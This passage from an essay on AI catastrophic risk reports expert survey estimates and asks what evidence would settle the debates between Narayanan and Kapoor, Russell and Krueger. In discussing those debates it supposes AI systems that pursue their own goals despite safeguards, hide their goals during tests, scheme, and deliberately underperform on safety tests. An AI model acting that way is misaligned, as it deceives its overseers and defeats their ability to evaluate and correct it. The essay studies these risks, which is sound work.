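| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
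| Unreliable systems | More than 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts rated deliberate attacks above AI with its own goals and, with safeguards, above unreliable systems too. But the gap between attacks and AI with its own goals is small, and the 95 per cent interval for attacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, includes the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. The top risk in the table, dangerous capabilities, gives some support to people who distrust the categories, because Saeri and colleagues define these capabilities as able to cause harm through misuse, misalignment or a simple failure.

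The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with accurate forecasting records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they were judging a far worse event, with at least 800 million deaths. The financial threshold also matters, because a very expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

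### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if an AI system passed careful trials in minor jobs, was given a more important one and then pursued a goal of its own despite working safeguards. The break-ins of 2026 were not such a case, because closing the internet connection would have stopped them. Very fast adoption in hospitals, power grids or armies would also count against their view, since their optimism depends on having time to correct mistakes.

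People who share Russell's worry need to say what good behaviour would reassure them, because a model that hides its goals would behave well too. The evidence would have to come from situations that a model cannot recognise as tests, or from its internal activity. Jha and colleagues suggest measuring how often methods that stop models making things up also make them better at scheming. They also suggest measuring whether models that better understand their situation are better able to underperform deliberately on safety tests. If several generations of stronger models showed neither effect, the case for treating wrong goals as the greater danger would weaken.

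Those who fear malicious people most care less about the number of attacks than about the damage. If anyone could download highly capable models for several years, and losses from cyberattacks fell because defenders used those models to repair their software, that would suggest that AI helps defenders more than attackers. It would be weaker evidence about biological weapons, where a single successful attack could outweigh years of good results.

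The structural view predicts that organisations under the same pressure will fail in similar ways, whoever runs them. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that sell similar systems in the same market. If one has far fewer serious incidents year after year without losing its customers, its managers' choices matter more than Krueger's argument implies. If careful companies keep losing business to careless ones, or drop their safeguards to keep up, replacing the individuals who make errors or act badly is not enough.
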